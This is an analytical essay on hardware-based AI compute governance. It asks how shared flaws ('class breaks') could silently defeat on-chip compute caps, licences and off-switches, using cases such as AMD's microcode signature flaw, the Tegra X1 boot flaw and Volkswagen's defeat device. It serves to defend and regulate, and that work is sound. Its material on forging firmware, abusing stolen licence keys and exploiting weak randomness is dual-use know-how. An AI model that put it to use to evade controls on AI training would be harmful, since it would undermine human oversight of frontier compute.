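# Class breaks in silently enforced AI chip rules: how long a failure could go unseen and which checks would reveal it

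## What silently enforced chip rules are, and what a class break is

Developers train large AI models on specialised chips, using thousands at a time for the biggest models. Only a few firms can make these chips, and a data centre full of them draws enough power to be hard to hide, so governments and researchers treat the hardware as a place to apply rules on AI. Export controls already limit who may buy the chips. Other proposals would build the rule into the chip itself. For instance, the chip would count the computation that goes into a model and stop at a set limit. In some of these designs, known as silent local enforcement, the chip also sends no report of its use or condition to anyone.

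Chips of one design share their circuits and usually their firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip and that its maker can usually update after sale. One flaw may therefore defeat the rule on every chip of that design. Security specialists call such a flaw a class break. When a class break defeats a silently enforced rule, the regulator gets no signal, because the chips send nothing whether or not they still apply the rule.

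### Rules that a chip could apply to itself

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways of governing AI through hardware, including four rules that a chip could in principle apply on its own.

A cap on training compute limits the arithmetic that goes into one model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but it relies on developers to report the figure. Counting FLOP on the chips themselves is hard because each chip performs only part of the run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each chip attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result it passes on, giving the number of operations used to produce it. The total is found by tracing the receipts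 back to the model's random starting weights and adding up the operations, counting each only once.

An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and the chip slows or stops without a valid one. An offline licence is one the regulator can deliver without a network connection. Ansari reports that in a scheme from researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out.

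Networking limits would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips and slowly with everything else (one proposal sets the outside limit at 1 GB per second), so that nobody could join enough chips together for a frontier training run. This rule may weaken the most of the four over time, because startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

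A location lock disables a chip that cannot show where it is. Landmark servers send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo on Yoshua Bengio's website, also lists compulsory safety tests during large training runs and limits on dataset size as possible rules.

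All of these depend on a few layers of security. The lowest is the root of trust, usually fixed at manufacture, on which all the chip's other security checks depend. The next is secure boot, which checks the maker's digital signature on the firmware when the chip starts and runs only firmware that passes. The firmware then applies the rule. The same keys allow attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity or the firmware it is running. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, already has all of this, with keys that Nvidia fuses into the silicon at the factory, but these features were designed to let customers share cloud machines safely. The RAND researchers warn that they do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. An owner who wants to escape a rule has the physical access needed to attempt one.

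The flexHEG design tries to close that gap. It places the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes between them. If someone opens the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless its owner regularly installs a firmware update, for example every three months.

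### Four degrees of disclosure

Proposals that look alike on paper can differ a good deal in what they let out of the chip.

- Nothing leaves. The original flexHEG concept, which David "davidad" Dalrymple developed, belongs here, and so would a plain compute cap that halts the chip at its limit. Messages can still come in. A chip can receive a broadcast firmware update much as a radio receives a programme, without answering.
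- Only licence requests leave. RAND's offline licensing fits here, as does an off-switch by Petrie that spreads the lock over thousands of small circuits on the chip. The licensor learns that somebody wants a chip to keep running. The request need not show what the chip has computed or whether its lock still works.
- Signed statements about the chip's state leave. Attestation is the basic case, and a reply to a location server is another. A flexHEG device could go further and certify that a model took less than a stated amount of compute, without giving the actual figure.
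- Usage data leaves. One scheme that Ansari describes, by Shavit, has firmware save snapshots of a model's weights during training, so that inspectors can later check what the chip was doing. Owners of flexHEG devices could likewise hand over the detailed receipts. Cloud companies' billing records of chip-hours and power draw come from the data centre and not from the chip, but they give a regulator some of the same information.

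A chip enforces its rule silently if it sends nothing or sends only licence requests. Signed statements and usage data are both telemetry, which is data a device sends out about its own use or condition. Whether enforcement is silent depends on configuration as much as on hardware, since the same flexHEG device could be configured for any of the four degrees.

### What exists and what is still a design

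In April 2026, Ansari sorted the twenty mechanisms into four tiers by readiness. Mechanisms in the top tier have production systems or functional prototypes. Those in the second need engineering but no new research, those in the third are plausible but have no working prototype, and those in the fourth are only concepts.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection, cloud providers' records, coarse power monitoring, export controls |
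| Near-term | Location checks by software, attestation of the kind cloud companies use, chip registries |
| Needs research and development | On-chip FLOP counting, licences that hardware enforces, off-switches, flexHEG |
| Speculative | On-chip networking limits |

Every rule that a chip would enforce by itself is in the lower half. Methods that work today mostly monitor chips from outside. The closest product on the market to a self-enforced rule is Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for payment, but a customer who cheats Intel has far less at stake than a state that wants a forbidden model. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but they are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them.

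These ratings rest on published work, and where sources disagreed Ansari followed the more cautious one, so a chip firm could be further along in private. Even so, the flexHEG memo of August 2024 predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, and twenty months after the memo Ansari still listed the design among those without one. Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, whose estimate Ansari cites, estimated that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop fully, and that it would take 4 more years before enough chips in use had them. On those figures, a programme that began in January 2027 would reach that point between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

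American legislation is moving sooner, and towards outside checks. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad, to show whether smugglers have diverted them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the cost of the version that a House committee approved in March, and mentions on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a later text that does not direct the department to require a kill switch or a geofence. The June text lets the department require reports of tampering, whereas the March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), made them compulsory.

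The Act is not yet law. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that the last senator whose consent was needed had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. Congress had not released the final text or voted on it. Nvidia meanwhile announced that it would require specialised cloud customers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking processors' locations.

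### The case for silence

Outside checks are more readily available, but *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) gives reasons to want a chip that checks compliance locally and sends nothing. Law mostly works by penalising people after they break a rule, which is little use if a single violation could cause a catastrophe. Rivals will keep racing unless each is confident that nobody else has the technical option of cheating, and such a chip would give them that confidence. It would also remove the need for central chip registries, geolocation and "even human inspections", any of which a state might refuse on strategic grounds.

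Petrie and colleagues, describing Dalrymple's original concept, also make a civil-liberties argument for silent enforcement. No authority would need to know who owns a chip or where it is, so none could abuse that knowledge. The rules would also limit future rules, to stop a later government from adding a duty to report. Rival states have a further reason to prefer silent enforcement, because current ways of verifying what a competitor is training would require so much transparency that they could expose national secrets and speed the transfer of technology.

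I don't think any of this is naive, but it all depends on the memo's first requirement, that there be no technically viable way around the check.

Silence does no harm as long as that holds, because there is never a failure to report. Otherwise, the regulator has given up the registry and the inspections that could have revealed the failure.

By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple himself, had judged key parts of the original concept infeasible, at least for early versions. They argue that a computation does not reveal malicious intent, and that nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to test them against an owner who is trying to cheat. They add that states may see a binding ruleset inside their chips as a breach of sovereignty.

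The reason most relevant to class breaks is that the original concept needs the rule-checking, the update mechanism and the tamper protection all to be essentially flawless. The paper finds it implausible that anyone could justify such trust before the technology has seen wide use, and concludes that early versions will probably need occasional physical inspections in practice. That also brings back the need for a registry of owners and locations, since inspectors have to know where to go. The paper still favors chips whose basic functions work without "phoning home", and suggests that the best way to keep the spirit of the original is probably to use flexHEG for verification, with no forced updates. This is a large concession, and it seems right. How infrequent the inspections can be depends on how quickly a broken rule leads to harm.

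### Class breaks

The term "class break" comes from computer security. Schneier (2016) explains it in *Class Breaks* using door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with the next, even of the same design. With electronic hotel locks, however, an attacker who finds a flaw in the design may be able to make a key card that opens every door. If he publishes his software, people without his skill can open them too.

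Schneier compares the change to the difference between burglary and flood. Burglaries strike a few houses in a neighbourhood each year, while a flood reaches every house or none. He also points out that attackers, unlike floods, look for class breaks on purpose. Whoever finds one will keep using it until someone fixes the flaw.

AI chips can fail in both ways. Editing a chip's circuits with an ion beam in a laboratory is like picking a mechanical lock, because the work must be repeated for each chip. Ansari considers this economically implausible for thousands of chips, even with a state's resources. A flaw in the firmware's licence check is more like the hotel key card.

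### Knowing of a flaw and knowing of its use

If the attacker in Schneier's hotel example publishes the method, the manager learns of the flaw along with everyone else and can start replacing locks, but can't tell from the publication which rooms a thief has already entered. If the attacker keeps the method secret, the manager doesn't know that the locks are faulty or that anyone is exploiting the flaw.

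The same holds for chips. Suppose that a flaw makes the FLOP counter read too low on every chip of one generation. If a researcher presents the flaw at a conference, the regulator learns that the cap can fail, and it can test the claim and press the maker for an update. It still cannot tell which owners have used the flaw, because the chips send nothing, and more people can now use it. If someone instead uses a private exploit, which is an undisclosed method of defeating the rule, the regulator has no reason to start looking.

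Whether a flaw gets published also depends on who finds it. Academics gain from publishing, but a company or state that wants to train beyond the cap has reason to keep the flaw secret, since disclosure could lead to a fix. The users a regulator would most want to catch are therefore the least likely to disclose it, so a long period without published exploits is weak evidence that the rule still works.

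An inspector might also discover that someone has used a flaw before anyone has identified the flaw itself, for example by finding a training run far above the cap.

The detection lag is the time from the first use of a break to when the regulator learns of that use. Publishing the flaw does not end the lag, although it may prompt a search that uncovers the use. The tolerable lag is the longest detection lag that still leaves time to act before the harm that the rule exists to prevent. A hybrid check is any inspection, check-in or report that a regulator adds to local enforcement to reveal when that enforcement fails.

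## Working out how many chips one flaw would free

How much harm a class break can do depends partly on how many chips it frees, and a designer can estimate that number before anyone has found a flaw. The designer lists everything the chips have in common and asks what would follow if each item failed. Some shared items are inside the chip, such as its firmware. Others are far away from it, such as the private keys with which the maker signs firmware and the regulator signs licences. For each item there are three things to find out:

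- How many chips its failure would free, counting older and newer generations that contain the same item.
- Whether an attacker could copy the attack as software or would have to repeat it by hand on each chip.
- Whether the maker could repair the item after selling the chips.

The count is an upper limit. Someone who keeps an exploit private can use it only on chips they own or control, whereas any owner can use a published one.

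Copying matters because it lowers the cost of freeing many chips. Freeing n chips costs F + n × c, where F is the one-off cost of finding the flaw and building a tool, and c is the cost of applying the tool to each chip. As an invented example, suppose a firmware flaw costs $10 million to find and $1 per chip to use, while a laboratory method costs $1 million to work out and $20,000 of labour per chip. For ten chips, the laboratory method is far cheaper. For 10,000 chips, the firmware flaw still costs about $10 million, while the laboratory method costs $201 million. Rohlf (2024) argues that rules built into chips need the cost of an attack to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A memory error shared by every chip would make the attack very cheap, whereas the need to extract a different key from each chip could make it much more expensive.

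### What the chips share

The table below applies the three questions to the parts that most proposals share. The last row covers a secret unique to each chip, for contrast.

| Item | Chips that its failure frees | How the attack spreads | Repair after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | All that run the flawed version, often across generations | As software | By an update, if owners install it and the chip refuses older versions |
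| Firmware-signing key | All that trust the key | As software, because forged firmware passes the check | Only if the chips can reject the stolen key and already trust another |
| Licence-signing key | All that accept licences signed with it | As software, because the thief can issue licences | By an update if the key is in firmware, but not if it is part of the circuit |
| Boot code fixed in silicon | All made with that code, often several generations | As software, though someone may have to connect to each chip | Only on new chips, though an update can sometimes switch off the affected function |
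| Logic of the rule's own circuits | All of that design | Usually as software | Rarely, and only where firmware can work around the error |
| Updates from the maker | All that install a faulty one | With the update itself, so no attacker is necessary | By another update, if owners install it |
| A secret unique to each chip | One | By hand | Seldom needed, since other chips stay locked |

Unlike the other failures, a stolen signing key involves no fault in the chips. They correctly accept the thief's licences because the signatures are valid, so an engineer could test a chip for months and find nothing wrong.

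An update repairs a flaw only if owners install it, and an owner who is exploiting the flaw has good reason to refuse. The flexHEG design therefore includes the option of blocking a chip that misses its regular update. But compulsory updates would also spread the maker's own mistakes to every chip within one update period. Nvidia, for example, once mistakenly released a driver that switched off its own limit on cryptocurrency mining.

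The second question can also mislead, because an attack that begins with physical work on one chip may produce software that works on others. *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust*, an entry in a threat catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, describes a range of industrial controllers that Siemens loaded with the same secret cryptographic material. An attacker can remove or tap the security chip in one controller and then produce altered firmware that the others accept. The number of chips one flaw would free therefore depends on whether the laboratory work yields something that can be used on the next chip.

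### A signature check on AMD processors

AMD's processors contain microcode, a layer of low-level instructions that AMD can update after sale. Each processor checks AMD's signature on an update before loading it. Five Google researchers found they could forge that signature. According to TechSpot, AMD had built the check on a cryptographic function unsuited to the job and had used an example key from public documentation since the first generation of Zen processors.

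Zen processors went on sale in 2017, so the flaw had been in AMD's products for about seven years when Google reported it on 25 September 2024. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces Google's advisory, which went public on 3 February 2025 and listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected. TechSpot reported that the flaw covered the whole product line, from home computers to servers. AMD added Zen 5 on 7 April, so for two months anyone counting vulnerable chips from the public list would have missed a generation. A regulator should therefore treat the first published count as a minimum.

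AMD gave its customers a fix for this flaw under embargo in December 2024, about twelve weeks after Google's report. A complete fix also needs new start-up software from the computer's manufacturer, and Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that operating-system updates alone are not enough. The long supply chain also made the flaw hard to keep secret. In January, about two weeks before the planned disclosure, participants in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Solar Designer noticed that a computer maker had apparently released the patch early.

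An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine to use the flaw. That is a real barrier for an ordinary cloud customer, but the machine's owner, whom the regulator worries about under a compute rule, already has those rights. Standard severity scores are lower for flaws that need such rights, so they understate the danger to a compute rule. Tom's Hardware reported that in March 2025 Google released downloadable tools that let others load their own microcode on unpatched Zen 1 to Zen 4 chips.

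AMD's customers can confirm that a server has the fix by reading its attestation report. If the same flaw appeared in a chip that enforces a rule silently, the regulator would receive no such report and could not tell which owners had installed the fix. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), an advisory from a server maker, repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of the attack on any system. That is only weak reassurance because owners who altered their own processors would not report it.

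### Boot code in Nvidia's Tegra X1

The Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip inside the Nintendo Switch games console, had a flaw in its boot code, the first program a chip runs. Nvidia stores this code in memory that nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory. Kate Temkin, who worked with the Switch hacking project ReSwitched, found the flaw, a coding mistake in the recovery mode. Someone with a cable and access to the device at power-up could use it to run their own code before the chip's protections took effect.

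NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the official US record of the flaw, says it affects some Tegra processors released before 2016. *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018), from the module maker Toradex, listed products built on the older T20 and T30 chips as possibly affected, so the flaw seems to have passed from one generation to the next. Nvidia's TX1 board, which uses the X1 chip, came out in November 2015, according to Naked Security. The flaw was therefore in that chip for about two years and five months before it became public in April 2018, and probably for longer in its predecessors. Nintendo had shipped around 15 million Switch consoles by then, and HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit* reported that every one was vulnerable.

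More than one group evidently had the exploit before the public knew of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date*, a group called fail0verflow claimed to have found the flaw before Temkin. Temkin had agreed with Nvidia to wait until 15 June unless another group went public. She released her work in April because one had, according to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018).

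Nvidia could correct the boot code only in chips it had not yet made. Cisco, which used the X1 in some of its products, issued an update that permanently disabled the recovery mode (Cisco, 2018). An update like this protects a customer who fears an intruder, but someone trying to unlock their own console would not install it.

The need to connect a cable to each chip is a weak safeguard because it adds little labour. If connecting to one chip took a technician five minutes (an assumed figure), 10,000 chips would take about 830 hours, less than half a working year for one person. When a vendor plays down a flaw because it "requires physical access", a regulator should ask how many minutes of access it requires per chip.

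### Who can attack, and at what scale

Ansari separates three tiers of adversary, which helps show which rows of the table each could exploit. Commercial firms that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties mostly look for software weaknesses, such as an error in the code that checks licences. Well-funded groups outside government can also carry out some physical attacks, using commercially available equipment to measure a chip's power draw or disturb its voltage while it checks a licence. They can attack selected chips this way, but not on an industrial scale. States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wires and edit its circuits.

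The n × c term applies even to a state, because each chip needs its own preparation, time on an expensive machine and skilled staff, and a slip can destroy the chip. The tenth thousand chips cost nearly as much as the first thousand. Ansari therefore thinks states pose a more serious danger through backdoors inserted during design, packaging or manufacture. Such a backdoor would spread through an entire production run with no further labour, so it counts as a class break.

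Ansari concludes from this that protection need not be perfect. It should cost firms and private groups more to defeat than to obey, and it should leave evidence when a state attacks its own chips. This is reasonable for physical attacks but less reassuring for shared flaws, because a working exploit removes most of the difference between the tiers. After March 2025, a small company could use Google's tools to load its own microcode on an unpatched AMD server without Google's expertise. Evidence on the chip also helps only once someone examines it.

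For the same reason, tamper protection addresses only part of the problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop with hardware-security researchers, called for protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Such protection raises the labour needed to tamper with each chip, but it doesn't address an error that an attacker can reach through the chip's normal inputs.

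### Petrie's thousands of locks

The most ambitious attempt to make attackers work chip by chip is the off-switch that Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed. It scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data, and works through the following cycle:

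1. At power-on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so it refuses to do its job.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority that grants licences.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops again.

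A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of it.

Defenders of computer systems usually have to stop every attack, because a single success is enough for the attacker. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, since an attacker would have to "circumvent every single security block" without damaging the chip. Elsewhere in the paper, he says the attacker would have to circumvent only a majority of the blocks.

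The claim holds up well against physical editing on either version. With 1,000 blocks per chip and 10,000 chips, the scale of unauthorised use that Petrie sets out to prevent, defeating every block would take 10 million edits. If each edit took one hour (again an assumed figure), a single machine would need more than 1,100 years, or more than 550 to defeat only half the blocks. Petrie adds that most of the common editing tools are too coarse for the newest chips, and that placing security transistors right beside working ones makes each edit risky. Disturbing the voltage isn't easy either, because the attacker would have to fool thousands of separate circuits.

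Ansari doubts that a block of 40,000 transistors has enough room for defences against power measurement and voltage attacks. The doubt is fair, but the blocks could be much larger. If each grew tenfold, 1,000 of them would still occupy only 0.5% of an H100.

Adding more blocks doesn't protect against errors they share. If the blocks are copies of one circuit, they contain the same mistakes, and an input that gets past one of them gets past all of them, on every chip. Chips can also share a gap in coverage. Petrie notes that an attacker might rewrite a workload to use only paths through the chip that no block guards, and he proposes an audit of the layout to rule this out. If the auditors missed such a path, it would exist on every chip with that layout, and the rewritten workload would spread as software.

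A flaw in one shared part, the random number generator, could free many chips at once. Its numbers stop an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, every block licensed twice a day for five years, which comes to about 3.7 trillion licences (he gives 36 trillion, apparently a multiplication error). With 128 random bits in each number, the chance that a new number matches an old one is negligible. If a fault in the generator left only 40 of those bits unpredictable, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible numbers, fewer than the licences already issued, and owners who pooled their old licences could answer most requests without the authority. A fault of this general kind reached the market in AMD's Zen 5 processors, where one instruction for generating random numbers could return zero too often while signalling that it had worked.

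### How far variety and separate keys help

Petrie anticipates much of this. He suggests combining several sources of randomness and putting several block designs on each chip. Some designs would use different signature methods, including ones that should resist quantum computers. Others would replace random numbers with a stored counter, or avoid cryptography and rely on a long secret shared by the block and the authority.

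With a mix of designs, the attacker has to find a flaw in each one, so defeating 10,000 blocks in four designs takes only four flaws. That can still be much safer than using a single design. If an attacker had a one-in-five chance of knowing a usable flaw in any one design, and the chances were independent, the chance of having all four would be 1 in 625. They are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since the same engineers may write all four designs from one specification and with the same design software. A 1% chance of a mistake common to all four would be about six times as large as the 1-in-625 risk. The attacker may also need fewer than four flaws if defeating a majority of blocks is enough.

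Petrie also proposes making several physical layouts from one logical design. This would hinder someone editing circuits, who would have to map each layout separately. It would not protect against a logical error, because every layout would reproduce it.

The licence-signing key is shared even if the blocks are not. Petrie acknowledges that a thief who obtained it could issue unlimited licences and bypass the mechanism completely. He proposes requiring several independent parties to sign together, keeping the keys in specially protected hardware, and giving different batches of chips different keys. Separate keys limit the damage more when the batches are smaller. If a million chips were split into ten equal batches, one stolen key could free as many as 100,000 chips, ten times the number Petrie wants to protect against. Limiting the loss to 10,000 chips would take a hundred batches. The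 keys would also have to be stored in different places, so that a thief who broke into one vault could not take them all.

In Petrie's main version, the key that checks licences is built into the circuit, so nobody can misconfigure it later. But the maker also cannot replace a stolen key on chips already sold, and each new batch key requires a change to the masks that print the circuit. The versions that rely on stored secrets avoid these problems. Each block can have its own secret, so extracting one frees only that block. However, the authority has to keep a copy of every secret, and the file of copies belongs on the list of shared items.

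Petrie's claim therefore holds for physical attacks but not in general. The small size of his blocks does help against shared errors, because engineers can examine a circuit of 40,000 transistors far more thoroughly than the large body of firmware on a modern AI chip. Ansari considers the single guarantee processor in the flexHEG design easier to protect physically than these blocks, but one successful attack on it opens the whole chip.

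### How likely a shared flaw is

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, partly because individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly defeated the hardware security of leading companies. In 2020, for instance, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. The security academics interviewed for the paper said that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia had no programme that paid for reports of flaws.

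Other reasons are harder to change. A region dedicated only to security would be simpler to check, but AI chips lack one, and Nvidia's chips rely on a processor with broader duties. Adding security can slow a chip or delay its release, and customers pay for speed. In an agreement between rival states, the verifying side might not trust the chips' supplier, and the chips might run in a building that the other side controls. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have unfixable design flaws that let owners bypass them.

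Some evidence points the other way. Public methods for unlocking iPhones were common in the early 2010s, but by 2024 they worked only on phones whose software was years out of date. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chip features may be secure enough. But Rohlf points out that defeating an export control is worth much more than unlocking a phone, so a state would invest far more in trying. The iPhone record also covers only published methods.

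Finding flaws may be getting easier too. Petrie and colleagues recommend building the flexHEG guarantee processor on an open-source root of trust, and Caliptra is one of the two they name. *Mjolnir* (2026) reports that AI agents searching such designs found several vulnerabilities in Caliptra. One, rated high-severity, allowed attackers to bypass the authentication of firmware updates, and another allowed them to bypass secure boot. The secure boot flaw involved code from the ROM, which can't be changed after manufacture, so chips already built with that version might keep the flaw for life.

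An open design is still probably the better choice, because defenders can run the same search and fix the code before production. But if several chipmakers adopt one open root of trust, a flaw in it could free chips from all of them, so the regulator would have to count the chips sold by every maker that used it.

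## How earlier failures of unmonitored rules came to light

No AI chip on the market yet enforces a compute cap or an operating licence, so there is no record of how long a break in such a rule would go unnoticed. The nearest evidence comes from other devices that enforced a rule on their owners without reporting to anyone whether it still worked. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining failed within weeks of its announcement, and the press covered the failure. Volkswagen's diesel cars exceeded American pollution limits for about six years before road tests exposed them. DirecTV, a satellite broadcaster, knew for years that people were altering its access cards but could not identify them.

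### Nvidia's mining limit

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by repeating a calculation that graphics chips do well. Their demand for graphics cards pushed up prices and made the cards hard for gamers to get. In February 2021 Nvidia announced that its new $329 RTX 3060 card would mine Ethereum, a popular currency, at only half speed. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* explains that the limit relied on a secure exchange between the chip, the card's firmware and the driver (the software a computer uses to control the card). Nvidia had assured reporters that the limit was "not just a driver thing".

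Owners could nevertheless remove the mining limit just by installing a driver. Nvidia had prepared the driver, numbered 470.05, as a test version for developers, and it went out through Microsoft's preview programme for Windows. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* quotes the company's statement that the driver contained internal development code that lifted the limit "in some configurations".

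Miners had been claiming for several days that they had beaten the limit. *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (Tyson, 2021) points out that some were actually mining Ravencoin, a different currency. The first reliable report came on 15 March, and two other news sites that had the driver soon confirmed it by measuring mining speed on their own cards. A regulator that kept a few chips of each design could test such claims in the same way.

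Nvidia admitted the mistake about a day after the news broke and withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* noted that many copies were already online. Withdrawing a faulty release does not stop owners who have saved a copy from using it.

The company then revised the limit and in May 2021 extended it to more of its cards. Outside programmers defeated the revised version in stages, and by August mining software could reach about 70% of full speed. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* credits this to NiceHash, a mining-software company, while PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* credits a rival program called NBMiner.

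On 7 May 2022 NiceHash announced that it had removed the limit completely on every affected model except two. The Polish site Benchmark.pl tested the claim on one of the faster cards and measured 117 million calculations per second, compared with 85 to 88 million using the earlier partial methods. Some owners of other models saw no improvement. The two exceptions used a newer version of the limit. On 19 May, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported that NiceHash had recovered 90% of their speed.

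NiceHash advertised the result but kept the method secret, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to fix, as Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggests. Nvidia therefore learned on the day of release that the limit had failed and on which cards, but not why. The announcement also didn't show how many people were using the software. NiceHash claimed to be freeing computing power for "millions of people", but that was advertising, and there is no reliable public count.

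The announcement is also little help in estimating the detection lag, which is measured from first use, because NiceHash chose when to make it. If its staff or anyone else had been mining at full speed for months before 7 May, nobody outside would have known.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

A carmaker may sell a model in the United States only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that it meets pollution limits, including one on nitrogen oxides. Software in the car runs the emission controls after the sale, and in these years no car reported its emissions to the agency. The EPA relied mainly on laboratory tests in which a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds.

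Volkswagen's engineers began work on a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. When they realised they could not both meet the nitrogen oxide limit and attract enough buyers, they decided to cheat on the test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. They wrote software that detected the standard test from signs such as the car's speed, steering wheel position and air pressure. The software let the emission controls work fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The first of these cars went on sale in 2008.

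In this case the carmaker itself broke the rules. Owners did nothing to their cars, and most had no idea anything was wrong. Repeating the official test would not have revealed the violation, because the software behaved correctly whenever it detected the test.

The discovery came from outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars, which Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The researchers compared the cars' emissions on the road with those in the laboratory, and in March 2014 they reported large discrepancies for the two Volkswagens.

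Establishing the cause took another eighteen months. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, worked with the EPA to question Volkswagen and ran its own tests, while the company's staff supplied data and innocent-sounding technical explanations. In 2014 Volkswagen also improved the cheating software and installed the new version in cars already on the road. It told regulators and customers that the update dealt with durability and emissions. A chip regulator that depends on the maker for firmware updates could be deceived in the same way.

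Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation, and the EPA made its accusation public on 18 September. The known extent then grew in steps:

- On 18 September the accusation covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, as reported in Associated Press' *EPA says VW intentionally violates clean air standards* (2015).
- On 22 September the company put the number at around eleven million worldwide, a figure it repeats in Volkswagen's *Key events*, part of its annual report for 2015.
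- On 2 November the EPA accused it of using similar software in larger 3.0-litre engines from model years 2014 to 2016.
- On 19 November Volkswagen told the agency that all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had such software. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a final American total of about 590,000.

Volkswagen's early account was too narrow because it blamed a single engine type. DieselNet, a trade website, noticed that the EPA's list included 2015 models and that Volkswagen had launched a newer engine for several of those. As with AMD's list of vulnerable processors, the first published extent was a minimum, but the full extent became known about two months after the admission because Volkswagen knew what it had put in every car.

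DieselNet reports that European studies had already been finding high emissions on the road for several years, but no regulator acted, even though most of the eleven million cars were in Europe. So the delay was partly due to a lack of follow-up. Measurements that conflict with official results are useful only if someone has the duty to investigate them and the power to demand an answer.

On 25 September 2015, a week after first accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its oversight. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars in use with the kind of portable equipment that had revealed its cheating.

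### DirecTV's access cards

DirecTV began broadcasting in 1994. Every customer's dish received the same scrambled signal, and a smart card, in effect a tiny computer, controlled which channels the receiver would unscramble. With an altered card, the receiver could unscramble every channel for free.

DirecTV's broadcast went only one way. Receivers could send back billing information over a phone line, but a company spokesman told Keough in *DirecTV Gets Aggressive on Signal Theft* that this gave DirecTV "no way" to tell whether somebody was using an altered card. The arrangement resembled an AI chip that sends only licence requests, since the company received messages from the device but not the information it needed to detect tampering.

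The best-documented failure concerns the H card, which DirecTV shipped with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (January 2001) reported that altered cards had been giving people free television for four years, so the first must have appeared within months of the card's release. Tech Monitor reported that DirecTV had about 9 million subscribers by September 2000.

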